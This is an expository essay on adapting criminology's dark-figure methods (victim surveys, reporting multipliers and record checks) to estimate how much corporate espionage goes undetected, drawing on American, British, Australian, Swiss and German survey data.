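# Estimating Undetected Espionage with Criminology's Dark-Figure Methods

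## The dark figure of crime and the case of espionage

The dark figure of crime refers to crimes that occurred but do not appear in official records. Police statistics include only offences that the police learn of and record, so they understate crime, slightly for car theft and greatly for fraud. Criminologists estimate much of the missing part with victimization surveys, in which they ask a sample of people or firms what crimes they suffered in a set period, whether or not anyone reported them to the police. They then compare the answers with the police count.

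Espionage against companies also has a dark figure, probably a large one. The Australian Institute of Criminology judged in *The cost of espionage* (2025) that the cases authorities have detected are only a small fraction of the activity threatening Australia. A family generally knows when its house has been burgled, but a technology company may never find out that a foreign government has copied its files. A method that starts by asking victims could therefore miss most espionage. It is unclear how many of criminology's methods still work when victims may not know about the crime.

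### From event to record

A crime reaches the statistics in five steps. It happens, the victim notices something, the victim recognises it as a crime, the victim reports it, and the police record it.

A family that comes home to a splintered door frame and an empty drawer knows almost at once that it has been burgled. It then decides whether to call the police, and many households don't. In the United States in 2024, victims reported 41% of burglaries and trespasses, compared with 75% of motor vehicle thefts, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025). Even when victims call, the police may not record the offence. In older British figures, which Angry Bear's *Crime and Punishment* reproduces from a policing textbook, victims reported 530 of 1,000 crimes against the public, and the police recorded 429, or about four in five of those reported.

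Suppose someone working for a foreign intelligence service gets hold of a chip engineer's password, logs in to the company's network at night and copies a folder of designs. The original folder stays in place, so the company will notice only if its monitoring flags the log-in or the outgoing traffic and somebody looks at the alert. Even then, the security team may take the log-in for the engineer working late, or find malicious software, remove it and attribute it to ordinary criminals. Espionage can also happen without a computer, and the Australian Institute of Criminology notes that targets sometimes mistake it for a legitimate exchange, such as an international research collaboration. A company that does understand what happened may keep quiet to protect its reputation. If it reports the case, the authorities still have to classify it, which is difficult because intruders work through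 hacked accounts and falsified network addresses, the government behind them denies involvement, and it is hard to prove that an employee who took files meant to benefit a foreign power. The case may end up in public statistics as plain computer crime, or only in a security service's classified files.

Three rates describe these losses. The awareness rate, *a*, is the share of incidents that the victim notices and recognises as such, so it covers two of the steps at once. The reporting rate, *r*, is the share of noticed incidents that the victim reports to the authorities. The recording rate, *q*, is the share of reported incidents that the authorities enter in their records. If *N* incidents happen, the records contain

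*N* × *a* × *r* × *q*

and the dark figure is whatever remains of *N*. To get back from the records to the true number, one divides the recorded count by *a* × *r* × *q*. For household burglary this is manageable, since *a* is close to 1 and a survey can ask people directly about *r*. It isn't 1 for every theft: FutureLearn's *Shortcomings of the ways in which we measure crime* has the example of a pickpocket who takes ten pence that the owner did not know was there. But for crimes that cost a household anything much, criminologists can mostly treat the victim as a witness.

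"Unreported" and "undetected" crimes drop out of the count at different steps, though the two words are often used as synonyms. Whether a survey can help depends on the step at which the crimes are lost. The invented figures below describe two kinds of crime that look identical in police records.

| | Victims always know, seldom report | Victims seldom know, always report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 100 |
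| Incidents victims notice and recognise | 100 | 25 |
| Incidents victims report | 25 | 25 |
| Incidents police record | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents a perfectly honest survey finds | 100 | 25 |

In both columns, the police count is 20 and the dark figure is 80. A survey with full participation and honest answers finds all 100 incidents in the first group but only 25 in the second. The researcher cannot tell from the answers which column applies. Someone who surveys the second group finds 25 incidents against 20 in the records and could easily conclude that the records are nearly complete.

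German criminologists distinguish two kinds of dark figure. *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (Haverkamp, 2020) defines the relative dark figure as crime that surveys of victims or offenders can reveal. Surveys cannot reveal the absolute or double dark figure, because the people involved do not see the event as a crime, do not remember it, or will not disclose it even to a researcher. (Some of the works Haverkamp cites use the second term only for acts that nobody noticed.) *Das Dunkelfeld* (2026), lecture notes for a current German criminology course, states that dark-figure research cannot reach the absolute dark field. Unreported intrusions belong to the relative dark figure and undetected ones to the absolute.

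The five steps also assume that the victim learns of the crime first and then reports it to the state. With espionage, a security agency that is watching the foreign service can learn of the intrusion first and tell the company.

### The constant ratio

The problem of undetected crime is as old as criminal statistics. France began to collect national figures on prosecutions and convictions in 1825, and the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet was among the first to analyse them. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831), he wrote that the observations covered only the crimes "known and judged" out of a total that would probably remain unknown forever. He therefore assumed a "pretty nearly invariable" relationship between the known offences and the total. Without this assumption, he conceded, every conclusion anyone had drawn from crime statistics would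 be false and absurd.

Quetelet's assumption was more careful than its later reputation suggests, because it allowed the ratio to differ between crimes. The ratio would be close to one for murder in a well-policed society, since someone notices when a person disappears. It might be lower for poisonings and very low for petty theft. According to Quetelet, the ratio depended on how active the justice system is, how carefully offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims know they have been wronged. It would stay constant as long as these factors did. They are roughly the influences on *q*, *r* and *a*.

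Quetelet inferred a constant ratio of recorded to unseen crime from the regularity of the French figures. Each year, 7,000 to 7,300 people came before the criminal tribunals, which convicted 61% of them, and about 170,000 came before the lower, correctional tribunals, which convicted 85%. The inference is weak because a fixed number of courts and prosecutors would also produce a steady number of cases, even if the amount of crime changed. And even a constant ratio only supports comparisons, of one year with another or of young men with older ones, and can't be used to estimate the total number of crimes.

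According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, scholars and officials generally continued to assume a constant ratio between recorded and actual crime through the first quarter of the twentieth century, although critics had by then pointed out the "dark figure" of undetected, unreported and unrecorded crime. Their remedy was to replace court figures with "offences known to the police", which are counted closer to the event. The criminologist Thorsten Sellin formulated the underlying principle that a crime rate loses value as an index with each procedural step away from the crime. The German review *Was wissen wir über die Kriminalität?* places the clear rejection of constant ratios as late as Sellin's work of 1951 and Inkeri Anttila's of 1966.

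Household surveys then provided estimates of the dark figure. *Crime and Its Impact* (1967), a report of the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, drew on a survey of 10,000 American households that found 949 burglaries per 100,000 people, compared with a police figure for individuals of about 300. Victims had not told the police of 42% of burglaries, 11% of car thefts and 90% of consumer frauds, most often because they thought the police could do nothing. Quetelet's assumption of a constant ratio allows for such differences between offences, but not for changes over time. The reporting rate for burglary was 58% in that survey and 41% in the American survey for 2024. The two surveys define burglary differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a constant rate.

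Biderman and Reiss (1967), who both ran surveys for the commission, described a dispute in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* between "realists", who wanted data to capture as much as possible of the crime that takes place, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it. They concluded that the main question about any new measure is which part of the dark figure it reveals, rather than how much, because every method is selective. A survey picks up what people remember, understand as crime and are willing to mention, much as police records pick up what people bring to the police.

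This matters more for espionage than for burglary, because there is less reason to expect any of Quetelet's four influences to stay constant. Foreign services change their methods and targets, and defenders improve their monitoring. Yet an assumption like Quetelet's is hard to do without. The Australian Institute of Criminology stresses how little espionage comes to light, but still assumes that the known cases of recent years reflect the general pattern. This assumption is milder than Quetelet's because it concerns the mix of cases rather than their number, but it also depends on detected cases resembling undetected ones.

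### What counts as espionage

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a firm's systems or information by or for a foreign government, whether from outside or through an insider. The Australian Institute of Criminology's two tests for espionage fit this definition well. Someone must have taken information or capabilities that the owner would not willingly have shared, and a state or state-sponsored actor must have been involved or stood to benefit. An employee who copies files because a foreign government has offered money or threatened relatives meets both tests, even without being an intelligence officer.

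Economic espionage is spying on firms for a foreign state, while industrial espionage is spying on firms by their competitors. Usage varies (the Australian study calls the state-sponsored kind "commercial" espionage), and older estimates often mix the two with other things. The US International Trade Commission surveyed over 5,000 American companies and estimated that intellectual property infringement in China cost US$48.2 billion in 2009, including losses from counterfeit consumer goods and pirated films. A British study estimated that year's losses from industrial espionage, which it defined as theft that gives a rival company an advantage, at £7.6 billion.

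The distinction is hard to apply when counting cases because it depends on who receives the information, and the theft itself can look the same either way. An engineer who leaves with a folder of designs may want to start a company, sell to a competitor, settle a grudge or supply a foreign ministry, and the former employer often has little way of telling which. A firm can therefore know about an intrusion without knowing whether it belongs in a count of state intrusions. Counting burglaries doesn't raise this problem, because the offence is the same whoever receives the stolen goods.

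### Who needs an estimate

The Australian study put the cost of espionage to the country at A$12.5 billion or more in the financial year 2023–24. The Australian Institute of Criminology calls this an underestimate, and the study gives no upper bound. The direct losses it itemises add up to roughly A$4.1 billion at most. The rest is what government, business and universities spend on protection and response, plus losses at federal agencies, which are not itemised. The total can't be used to judge whether that spending is too high or too low, because more spending would raise the total.

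A company's head of security has to decide how much to spend on defence without knowing how many intrusions go undetected. Suppose 2 in 100 comparable firms discover a state intrusion each year. If firms notice half of all intrusions, the true figure is about 4 in 100. If they notice one in twenty, it is 40 in 100, and a defence that looked too expensive may be worth its cost. The number of known cases is the same in both situations. The problem is especially acute for AI developers because an intruder can copy a trained model's files, and only a handful of cases at these firms are publicly known.

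Insurers pay only for intrusions that their clients discover, so undetected ones cost them nothing for now. When detection improves, clients may file claims for years of old intrusions at about the same time, and premiums based on past claims would be too low.

Governments must decide how much to spend on counter-intelligence and would like to know whether it works. Australia's security service, ASIO, counted 12 major disruptions of espionage and foreign interference in 2022 and 11 in 2023, more than in the previous eight years combined. Foreign services may have become more active, or ASIO may have become better at catching them. The number of disruptions alone does not distinguish a rise in *N* from a rise in the share of cases detected.

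There are three broad positions on what to do about this. The first is to survey firms, on the view that many know more than they report and that a well-designed questionnaire can get them to disclose it. The second is to measure intrusions without relying on the victims, either by inspecting a sample of firms for intruders or by comparing known cases with records the spies kept. The third and most sceptical position is that the share of intrusions nobody notices can't be determined from present data, so an honest researcher should give only a range, or no number.

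## How surveys of victims are compared with police records

The US National Crime Victimization Survey, which began in 1973, and the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1982 as the British Crime Survey, are large household surveys that became the models for estimating the dark figure of crime. In both, statisticians scale up the answers of a random sample to the whole population, then compare the total with the police count. Most of the difficulty is in counting each incident once, in the right period and category, and anyone who surveyed companies about state intrusions would face it too.

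### Sampling and weighting

Statisticians choose households for the American survey in two stages, first selecting metropolitan areas, counties or groups of counties, and then addresses within them. Interviewers try to speak to everyone aged 12 or over at each address. In a typical year they reach about 240,000 people in 150,000 households, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). Addresses for the British survey come from the Royal Mail's list of delivery points, and the interviewer questions one randomly chosen adult in each household.

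Victim surveys need large samples because serious crime is rare. Wesley Skogan points out in *Issues in the Measurement of Victimization* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1981) that about 1,500 people are enough for a national survey of incomes or opinions, since nearly everyone has something to report. Police figures for the mid-1960s suggested about 180 robberies a year for every 100,000 Americans. At that rate, a survey of 10,000 people would find about 18 robberies, and chance alone could easily make it 10 or 26. A Norwegian survey of 1,500 people found only 45 victims of violence or threats over two years.

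Each respondent carries a weight, which is roughly the number of people he or she stands for. If statisticians draw one household in 1,000, a burglary in a sampled household counts as 1,000 burglaries. The survey total is

*S* = Σ *wᵢyᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is the number of incidents that respondent *i* mentions and *wᵢ* is that respondent's weight. Statisticians adjust the weights so that the sample matches known population totals, and sometimes to patch holes in the fieldwork. In 2025 a lapse in US government funding cost the survey its October and November interviews. The Bureau of Justice Statistics therefore multiplied the base weights for the other four months of that half-year by 1.5, as Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, explain.

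Only 53% of eligible households took part that year, and 78% of the eligible people in those households gave an interview, so the survey reached roughly two in five of its intended respondents. Weighting can correct for young men being harder to reach than pensioners, but not for victims being harder to reach than other people of the same age and sex.

### Asking the questions

Because few people think of their experiences in legal categories, interviewers start with a screener, a list of plain questions about things that may have happened. They then fill in a detailed report on each incident the respondent mentions. *The National Crime Survey* (1981), Lehnen and Skogan's collection of working papers, explains that interviewers leave the details until the end of the screener because a respondent who has to describe each incident as it comes up may get bored or tired and "forget" the rest.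 In a 1971 pilot survey in Dayton and San Jose, two catch-all questions at the end of the screener, about anything else the respondent thought was a crime, brought in as many as 5% of the relevant incidents.

In half of its 11,000 households, the pilot also had one person answer for everybody, while in the other half each member answered individually. The households interviewed individually reported 2.1 times as many strong-arm robberies (robberies without a weapon), 1.5 times as many aggravated assaults and 1.2 times as many simple assaults. One member of a household may not know what happened to another, or may prefer not to say. The problem is likely to be worse in a company, where one manager may have to answer for thousands of colleagues.

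A more recent experiment shows how much the results depend on the questionnaire. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics randomly assigned half the households in its sample the old questionnaire and the other half a redesigned one. The table compares the results and gives the share of incidents that victims reported to the police, as measured with the old questionnaire. Rates are per 1,000 households for the three property crimes and per 1,000 people aged 12 or over for the rest.

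| Crime, United States, 2024 | Rate, old questionnaire | Rate, new questionnaire | Difference | Reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | +17% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% | 75% |
| Other household theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% | 25% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | −4% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | +31% | 40% |
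| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% | 24% |

The overall property crime rate was 97.6 with the old questionnaire and 138.0 with the new one. The new rate includes vandalism, but without it the rate is 127.6, still 31% higher than the old one. In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher noted that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. Motor vehicle theft is an exception, and forgetting probably doesn't explain it, since people tend to remember losing a car.

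The reporting rates can also be unstable. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate for robbery rose from 42% to 73%, while the rate for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes are statistically significant, but victims' habits seem unlikely to have changed so much in a year, and the old questionnaire went to only half the usual sample in 2024. The 2024 rates are the latest for the United States, because the preliminary results for 2025 don't include any.

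### Misdated and repeated incidents

Interviewers ask about a fixed period, called the reference period, which is the six months before the month of the interview in the American survey and twelve months in the British survey. People often remember events as more recent than they were. A woman whose bicycle was stolen in November may tell an interviewer in July that it was stolen in the spring. This error, called telescoping, inflates the total because older incidents are counted in the reference period. Schneider, Griffith and colleagues (1978), in *Portland Forward Records Check of Crime Victims*, compared survey answers from Portland, Oregon, with police reports of the same incidents. Respondents dated larcenies an average of 4.4 months too late, and 22% of the larcenies they placed in the reference period had happened before it.

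The American remedy is bounding, in which interviewers return to the same addresses every six months for several years with a record of what each household mentioned last time. If the woman already described her bicycle in January, the interviewer can spot the duplicate in July. The first interview at an address has no earlier record to check against, and the survey's designers expected only 75 to 80% of addresses to overlap from one round to the next. The British survey has traditionally interviewed each household only once, so it has no such record, though its interviewers can offer respondents a calendar to help them place events.

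A shorter reference period also makes dates more accurate, but it makes the survey more expensive. Halving the period roughly halves the number of incidents reported in each interview, so the sample has to double for the same precision.

Some victims cannot list their incidents one by one. A person whose partner is violent every week may know only that it happened "about twenty times". The Bureau of Justice Statistics counts such a series as the number of incidents the victim reports, up to 10. In 2023, series made up 1.5% of all victimizations and 3.8% of violent ones. In England and Wales, the limit was five for decades. In 2019, the Office for National Statistics replaced it with a separate limit for each type of crime, set to affect only about the top 2% of victims. A cap prevents a few very high answers from swinging the national rate, but it undercounts crimes against the people victimized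 most often.

Skogan questioned the assumption that crimes are always separate events, since some are closer to a continuous process. Network intrusions can be hard to count for the same reason. An intruder who stays in a network for eight months and copies files on twenty nights could count as one incident or twenty, so a survey would need a rule for counting such cases before interviews begin.

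### From two totals to an estimate

Suppose respondents mention every incident they noticed. The survey total is then *S* = *N* × *a*, the number of incidents times the awareness rate. The recorded total is *C* = *N* × *a* × *r* × *q*. Dividing one by the other gives

*C*/*S* = *rq*

and the number of incidents that victims noticed but the police did not record is *S* − *C*. The awareness rate has dropped out of the ratio, so the comparison covers only crimes that victims noticed.

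In the older British figures (530 reports and 429 police records per 1,000 crimes), *C*/*S* is 0.43 and *S* − *C* is 571. Interviewers also ask whether the victim told the police, so the survey provides *r* separately (0.53). Dividing 0.43 by 0.53 gives a recording rate *q* of 0.81. A researcher can therefore estimate how many reports the police don't record without seeing a police file.

This works only if *S* and *C* count the same things. In *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, Remrey and Tinney (2026) compare the American survey with the national police figures and list the differences. The survey excludes homicide and crimes against businesses, children under 12, homeless people and people in institutions, all of which the police figures include. To make the categories more comparable, Remrey and Tinney remove simple assault from the survey's violent crimes. The periods also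 differ, since the 2024 survey covers crimes from July 2023 to November 2024. The police total is also partly an estimate because some agencies do not send complete data and the FBI estimates what is missing, according to its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

For violent crime, the comparison gives a believable answer. The old questionnaire gave an estimate of 2.54 million violent crimes other than simple assault in 2024, and victims said they had reported 60% of them, or about 1.53 million. Police recorded 3.7 per 1,000 residents, or 1.26 million in a country of about 340 million people. That makes *C*/*S* about 0.49 and *q* about 0.82, close to the British figure. The estimate of *q* is imprecise, though, because sampling error in the survey's count of reported crimes alone could put it anywhere from about 0.67 to slightly over 1.

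Survey and police figures for property crime can't be compared directly, because they use different units and cover different crimes. The survey rate is 97.6 per 1,000 households and the police rate is 17.9 per 1,000 residents, so dividing the second by the first gives a meaningless 18%. Converting both to numbers of crimes gives 13.1 million in the survey and about 6.1 million in police records. But victims said they had reported only 30.5% of the crimes in the survey, or 4.0 million. The police would then have recorded about 50% more crimes than were reported to them, which is impossible if the two totals cover the same crimes. The police figure includes shoplifting and burglaries of business premises, which a household survey cannot pick up. The American programme also surveyed businesses in its early years, but had stopped by 1981.

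The value of *S* − *C* for property crime also depends on the questionnaire. With the old one, it is about 7.0 million, and with the new one, excluding vandalism, it is about 10.9 million. Both calculations use the same police figure, and both results are too low because that figure includes crimes against businesses.

### The multiplier

Researchers often turn the ratio upside down. If victims report a share *r* of incidents, each report stands for 1/*r* incidents, and anyone with a count of reports can multiply it by that number. (Starting from police records, the multiplier is 1/*rq*.)

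Australian households report about three in four house break-ins to the police, so each report stands for about 1.3 break-ins. Malware is reported far less often. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) surveyed 10,593 computer users from online panels, and 21.5% said they had been victims of malware in the previous twelve months. Only 7.0% of these victims reported it to the police or to ReportCyber, the government's online reporting service, so each report stands for about 14 incidents.

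The multiplier for malware is much less reliable than the one for break-ins, because small changes in a low reporting rate have large effects. The reporting rate for malware was 9.5% in 2024, which gives a multiplier of 10.5. The rate then fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year, which would have raised the estimated number of incidents by 36% if the number of official reports had stayed the same. The same drop from 75% would raise the multiplier for break-ins by about 3%.

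The malware rate also covers only each victim's latest incident, and many victims had more than one in the year. A victim who reported the first attack, got no help and didn't report the next two counts as not reporting. The reverse happens when a victim ignores two minor infections and reports a serious third. The figure of 14 is therefore the number of latest incidents for each one reported. Applying it to all reports assumes that victims reported their earlier incidents at the same rate.

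### Testing the survey against police files

These comparisons use the survey to check police records, so researchers need another way to check the survey. The main method is the reverse record check, in which they interview a sample of victims from police files with the normal questionnaire and see whether the victims mention the recorded crime.

Lehnen and Skogan's collection describes how the US Census Bureau checked a victim survey against police records in San Jose, California, in January 1971. Staff drew 620 offence reports from the city's police files for 1970, spread evenly over the months, with about 140 each for burglary, larceny, robbery and assault, and 72 for rape. Interviewers did not know that the names came from the police. They asked each person about all of 1970, and researchers in Washington compared the answers with the files. A 1970 check in Baltimore used much the same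 method but included no rape cases.

| Crime on file | San Jose: victims interviewed | San Jose: mentioned the crime | Baltimore: victims interviewed | Baltimore: mentioned the crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 90% | 77 | 86% |
| Larceny | 84 | 81% | 83 | 75% |
| Robbery | 80 | 76% | 103 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 67% | – | – |
| Assault | 81 | 48% | 99 | 36% |
| All | 394 | 74% | 362 | 67% |

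The percentages are shares of the people interviewed. In San Jose, the interviewers reached only 394 of the 620 victims, mostly because they could not find the others. They heard about 292 of the sampled crimes, fewer than half. The researchers said that crime victims seemed harder to find than other people. A survey that misses these victims will undercount crime, however good its questions are.

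Respondents who answered for the full year mentioned about the same share of recent and older crimes, so a crime's age had less effect on recall than the designers had feared. But the dates were less accurate for older crimes, with interviewers obtaining the correct month for 67% of the crimes from the previous month, about 55% of those from two or three months back and roughly a third of the older ones. The designers concluded that a twelve-month period is no worse than six months for learning whether a crime happened, but that a shorter period is better for learning when it happened.

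If respondents mention only a share *m* of the incidents they noticed, the survey total is *N* × *a* × *m*, and *C*/*S* equals *rq*/*m* instead of *rq*. Suppose victims notice 1,000 assaults and the police record 300 of them. At San Jose's rate of 48%, the survey finds 480. The police then seem to have recorded 63% of assaults instead of 30%, and the estimate of unrecorded assaults is 180 instead of 700. Telescoping raises the survey total by adding incidents from outside the survey period, so an unbounded survey can come close to the right total by accident.

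A reverse check can measure *m* only for crimes in police files. The survey exists mainly to count unreported crimes, but nobody knows how well people remember those, as the San Jose researchers acknowledged. Victims probably remember them less well than reported crimes, since many go unreported because they seemed trivial.

In Portland, Schneider and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, searching police files for 476 incidents that respondents to a 1974 survey said they had reported. They searched by address, then within five blocks of it, and by name where the victim had given one. Seventy-seven incidents had addresses too vague to search. They found a definite match for 212 of the other 399 (53%) and no trace of 160. In six more cases, the police had mentioned the crime only in a report on another one, as happened with burglaries in apartment buildings.

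The 53% is best read as a rough lower limit on *q* in Portland, because some respondents may have said they called the police when they hadn't, and others may have given the wrong address. If every respondent had told the truth and the search had missed nothing, the police would have recorded only 53% of what victims reported, far below the rates of about 0.8 worked out above.

When researchers found the same crime in both the survey and police records, the crime type mostly matched. In both San Jose and Portland, it matched for 97% of burglaries and 82% of larcenies. For crimes against the person, it matched in 85% of cases in San Jose and about three-quarters in Portland. Portland victims' estimates of their losses were 24 to 48% higher in interviews than in police reports, and Schneider and colleagues could not establish which were wrong.

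### What the method needs from the victim

The comparison depends on whether victims noticed the crime, remember it, are willing to mention it and define it as the survey's designers do. The record checks show how far the last three conditions hold.

A respondent who does not mention a crime may have forgotten it or may be keeping quiet, and it is difficult to tell which. A result from San Jose suggests that silence is often deliberate. Victims of violent crime mentioned the incident 75% of the time when the offender was a stranger, 58% when it was someone they knew and 22% when it was a relative. People are unlikely to forget an attack by a relative more easily than one by a stranger, although some may not think of it as a crime. A company that suspects a trusted employee may be just as reluctant to talk.

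Definitions cause little trouble with burglary but much more with malware. In the Australian survey, 17.6% of respondents had "suspected malware", while only 3.2% had suffered ransomware attacks, which leave obvious signs such as a locked device. Some of the suspected cases may have been just a slow computer. A survey can therefore overcount as well as undercount, and comparing it with police records cannot show which incidents were real if most victims never report them.

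Whether an intrusion counts as espionage also depends on who was behind it, and victims report that less reliably than they report what happened. Among the matched crimes in Portland, the police files listed 25 in which the victim knew the suspect, but the victim told the interviewer so in only 13 of them.

The record checks cannot test whether victims notice crimes. Everyone in the San Jose and Baltimore samples was listed in police files as a crime victim, and everyone in the Portland sample had told an interviewer about a crime.

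## The case for surveying firms about espionage

A survey can find intrusions that firms noticed but did not disclose, though not those they never noticed. If firms know of far more intrusions than they report to the authorities, a survey could uncover much of the dark figure at modest cost.

### What firms keep to themselves

A company that reports espionage to the police risks losing the confidence of investors, customers and staff if the case becomes public. Glitz, Kohaut and Möller (2025), in *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage*, give this as a common reason for not reporting. A researcher who promises confidentiality won't prosecute anyone or name the company, so the company risks little by answering honestly.

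Evidence from Switzerland suggests that firms keep much of what they know about espionage to themselves. In *Wirtschaftsspionage in der Schweiz*, Zwahlen, Marti and colleagues (2020) surveyed companies for the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service. The Federal Statistical Office drew a random sample of 3,065 companies with at least five employees, all from industries that the intelligence service had selected. Staff telephoned the companies to find the right person and encourage them to fill in an online questionnaire. Of the companies sampled, 687 took part and 362 (12% of the sample) completed the questionnaire. Of the 426 that answered the question about incidents, 30 had noticed economic espionage and another 34 suspected it. The study's definition of economic espionage is broader than spying for a state, because it covers secrets that go to any foreign recipient, including a private company.

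The researchers also asked how firms had handled these cases. In 47% of the answers, the firm had reported none of them, and in only 13% it had gone to the police or prosecutors. If 13% were the reporting rate, there would be nearly eight cases for each official report. The rate is probably somewhat higher, because firms could give several answers and the percentages seem to refer to the 88 answers rather than the 64 firms. In that case, 13% is about 11 reports, which for 64 firms would be a rate of 17%, or one report for every six cases. The numbers are tiny and include mere suspicions, but they fit the view that police files contain only a small part of what firms know.

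Button (2019), in *Economic and industrial espionage*, points out that the authorities often count the cases they do hear about as theft or hacking. A survey also avoids this misclassification.

A survey also has an advantage over any list of known cases, because a random sample includes firms where nothing happened, and nobody can calculate a rate without them. The Australian Institute of Criminology describes a 2010 study at Texas A&M University whose researchers had only 12 public cases of economic espionage. They could not estimate the average loss in dollars and instead built a model that rates an incident's severity as low, medium or high. Public cases are also an unusual selection, since each had to interest a prosecutor or a journalist. A random sample avoids this bias if the firms that answer resemble those that refuse.

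### Two German surveys

Two large recent surveys of espionage against firms in Germany produced very different results. The first is part of the Establishment Panel of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which belongs to the Federal Employment Agency. Each year the IAB surveys about 15,000 establishments (individual workplaces, such as a plant or an office) on their business and employment, and in 2023 it added questions on espionage. Most earlier German data came from consultancies that surveyed a few hundred firms, often with response rates below 10%.

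The second survey is by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, which has studied the subject since 2015. Its latest results, in *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), come from telephone interviews between April and June.

| | IAB Establishment Panel 2023 | Bitkom 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Establishments with at least one employee covered by social security | Companies with at least 10 employees and €1 million in annual turnover |
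| Sample | About 15,000 | 1,003 |
| Main subject | Business and employment | Theft, espionage and sabotage |
| Incidents covered | Theft of data, documents, samples or machines; eavesdropping; hacker attacks; other attacks | Much the same, plus sabotage and theft of IT or telephone equipment |
| Period | Five years | Twelve months |
| Response rate | About 70% of earlier participants, 11% of new ones | Not published |
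| Certain cases | 8.9% | 67% |
| Suspected cases | 7.3%, including firms that also had a certain case | 29%, not including firms with a certain case |

The IAB figures vary in ways that are consistent with espionage. Among establishments that do research and development, 22% had a confirmed attack, compared with 8.3% of the others. Attacks were also more common among exporters than non-exporters (14.4% against 7.9%) and among establishments with 200 or more employees than those with fewer than ten (19.9% against 7.3%). The rate in information and communication was 15.5%. A list of known cases would not allow these comparisons. Only about 5% of German businesses do research, though, so these businesses make up about one in eight of those with a confirmed attack.

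Not all of these attacks were espionage. Most were hacks of IT systems, and Glitz and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have included ransomware, which criminals use to lock a firm's data and demand payment. Only 1.9% of establishments reported a confirmed digital theft of data.

### Why the results are so far apart

The IAB's figure covers five years and Bitkom's covers one, which should have made the IAB's higher. If different establishments were attacked each year, the IAB's 8.9% would mean about 1.8% a year. If the same ones were attacked every year, the annual figure could be as high as 8.9%. Bitkom's 67% is therefore between 7 and 38 times the IAB's annual rate.

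Company size explains a little of this. Bitkom leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are attacked less often. But in the IAB data the rate is 10.9% for establishments with 10 to 49 employees and at most 19.9% in any larger group, so no mix of these groups could produce a rate near 67%.

Glitz and colleagues, who compared their results with Bitkom's 81% for 2024, also point to Bitkom's broader definition, which includes sabotage and the theft of a laptop even if the thief only wanted to sell it. The definition matters, but the gap is just as striking for digital theft of business data, which both surveys cover. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 30% of companies were certain that this had happened to them in the past twelve months. The corresponding IAB figure is 1.9% over five years.

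A manager whose company has just had an incident may be more willing to take part in a telephone survey about espionage, and Glitz and colleagues say they cannot rule out such selection in Bitkom's sample. The selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. If 20% of companies had been affected, they would have to be eight times as likely as the others to take part to produce a survey result of 67%. Such selection is less likely in the IAB panel, since few establishments would join or leave a general survey because of one page about espionage.

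The respondents probably differ too. Bitkom seeks out the executives responsible for security, mainly in IT, who know about incidents that other managers never hear of. These executives may also count every attempted break-in that their software blocked. In a general business survey, the person answering may know little about security, much as one member of a household often missed crimes against the others in the American pilot survey of 1971. The IAB figure could therefore be too low even as a measure of what firms know.

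A third survey, by the security consultancy Corporate Trust, falls between the two. In 2017 it questioned 356 companies that met the same minimum size limits as Bitkom's, and 29.1% reported espionage or other leaks of information in the previous three years. The IAB panel remains the best basis for an estimate because its sample is large, its response rates are public and it covers firms of every size. Bitkom's survey is more useful for questions the IAB did not ask, such as who was behind the attacks, but its percentages apply to the companies that took part and may not hold for German business as a whole.

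### Where "one in three" comes from

Discussions of espionage often cite another figure, that one third of companies are spied on. Swissinfo reported the Bern study under the headline *One third of Swiss companies are spied on* and noted that a German study had found the same for small and medium-sized firms.

The Swiss figure of one third comes from a set of interviews separate from the random sample, in which 13 of 43 companies said they had been victims of espionage at least once. Forty-one of the 43 had volunteered after the intelligence service sent out information about the study, and companies that volunteer this way are likely to have more experience of espionage than most. They were also on better terms with the authorities. Most of the 13 victims had reported their cases to an authority, while reports to the police were rare in the random sample.

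Zwahlen and colleagues state in their summary that 15% of companies in their random sample had experienced an incident, but that figure combines 30 companies that had noticed one with 34 that only suspected one. The 30 alone are 7% of the companies that answered, with a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points either way. The 7% is close to the IAB's 8.9%, although the Swiss survey asked about incidents without a time limit and covered only industries thought to be at risk.

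The German study is WISKOS, a project on economic and industrial espionage. Its partners were the Max Planck Society's criminal law institute in Freiburg, the innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI and German police authorities. According to Hannover Messe's *Manuals aim to protect SMEs against industrial espionage*, about 30% of small and medium-sized firms had experienced espionage and about 50% had suspected it. Fraunhofer ISI (2018) analysed its own 2015 survey of German manufacturers and surveyed small and medium-sized firms in more detail about precautions and specific incidents. Other researchers on the project studied German criminal files and interviewed experts in several European countries.

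WISKOS counted spying by competitors together with spying for states. Its one-in-three figure doesn't cover a fixed period of a firm's past, so it can't be turned into an annual rate, and the Swiss interviews do little to confirm it. The project does support the argument that firms withhold information. DW's *German firms warned about industrial espionage* reported the project's finding that companies often fail to notify the authorities when they discover a breach.

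### Certain and suspected cases

Many firms are unsure whether anyone has spied on them. A survey can record these suspicions as a separate category, which police statistics seldom do. In the steps from event to record, a suspicion means that the victim has noticed something but has not recognised it as espionage.

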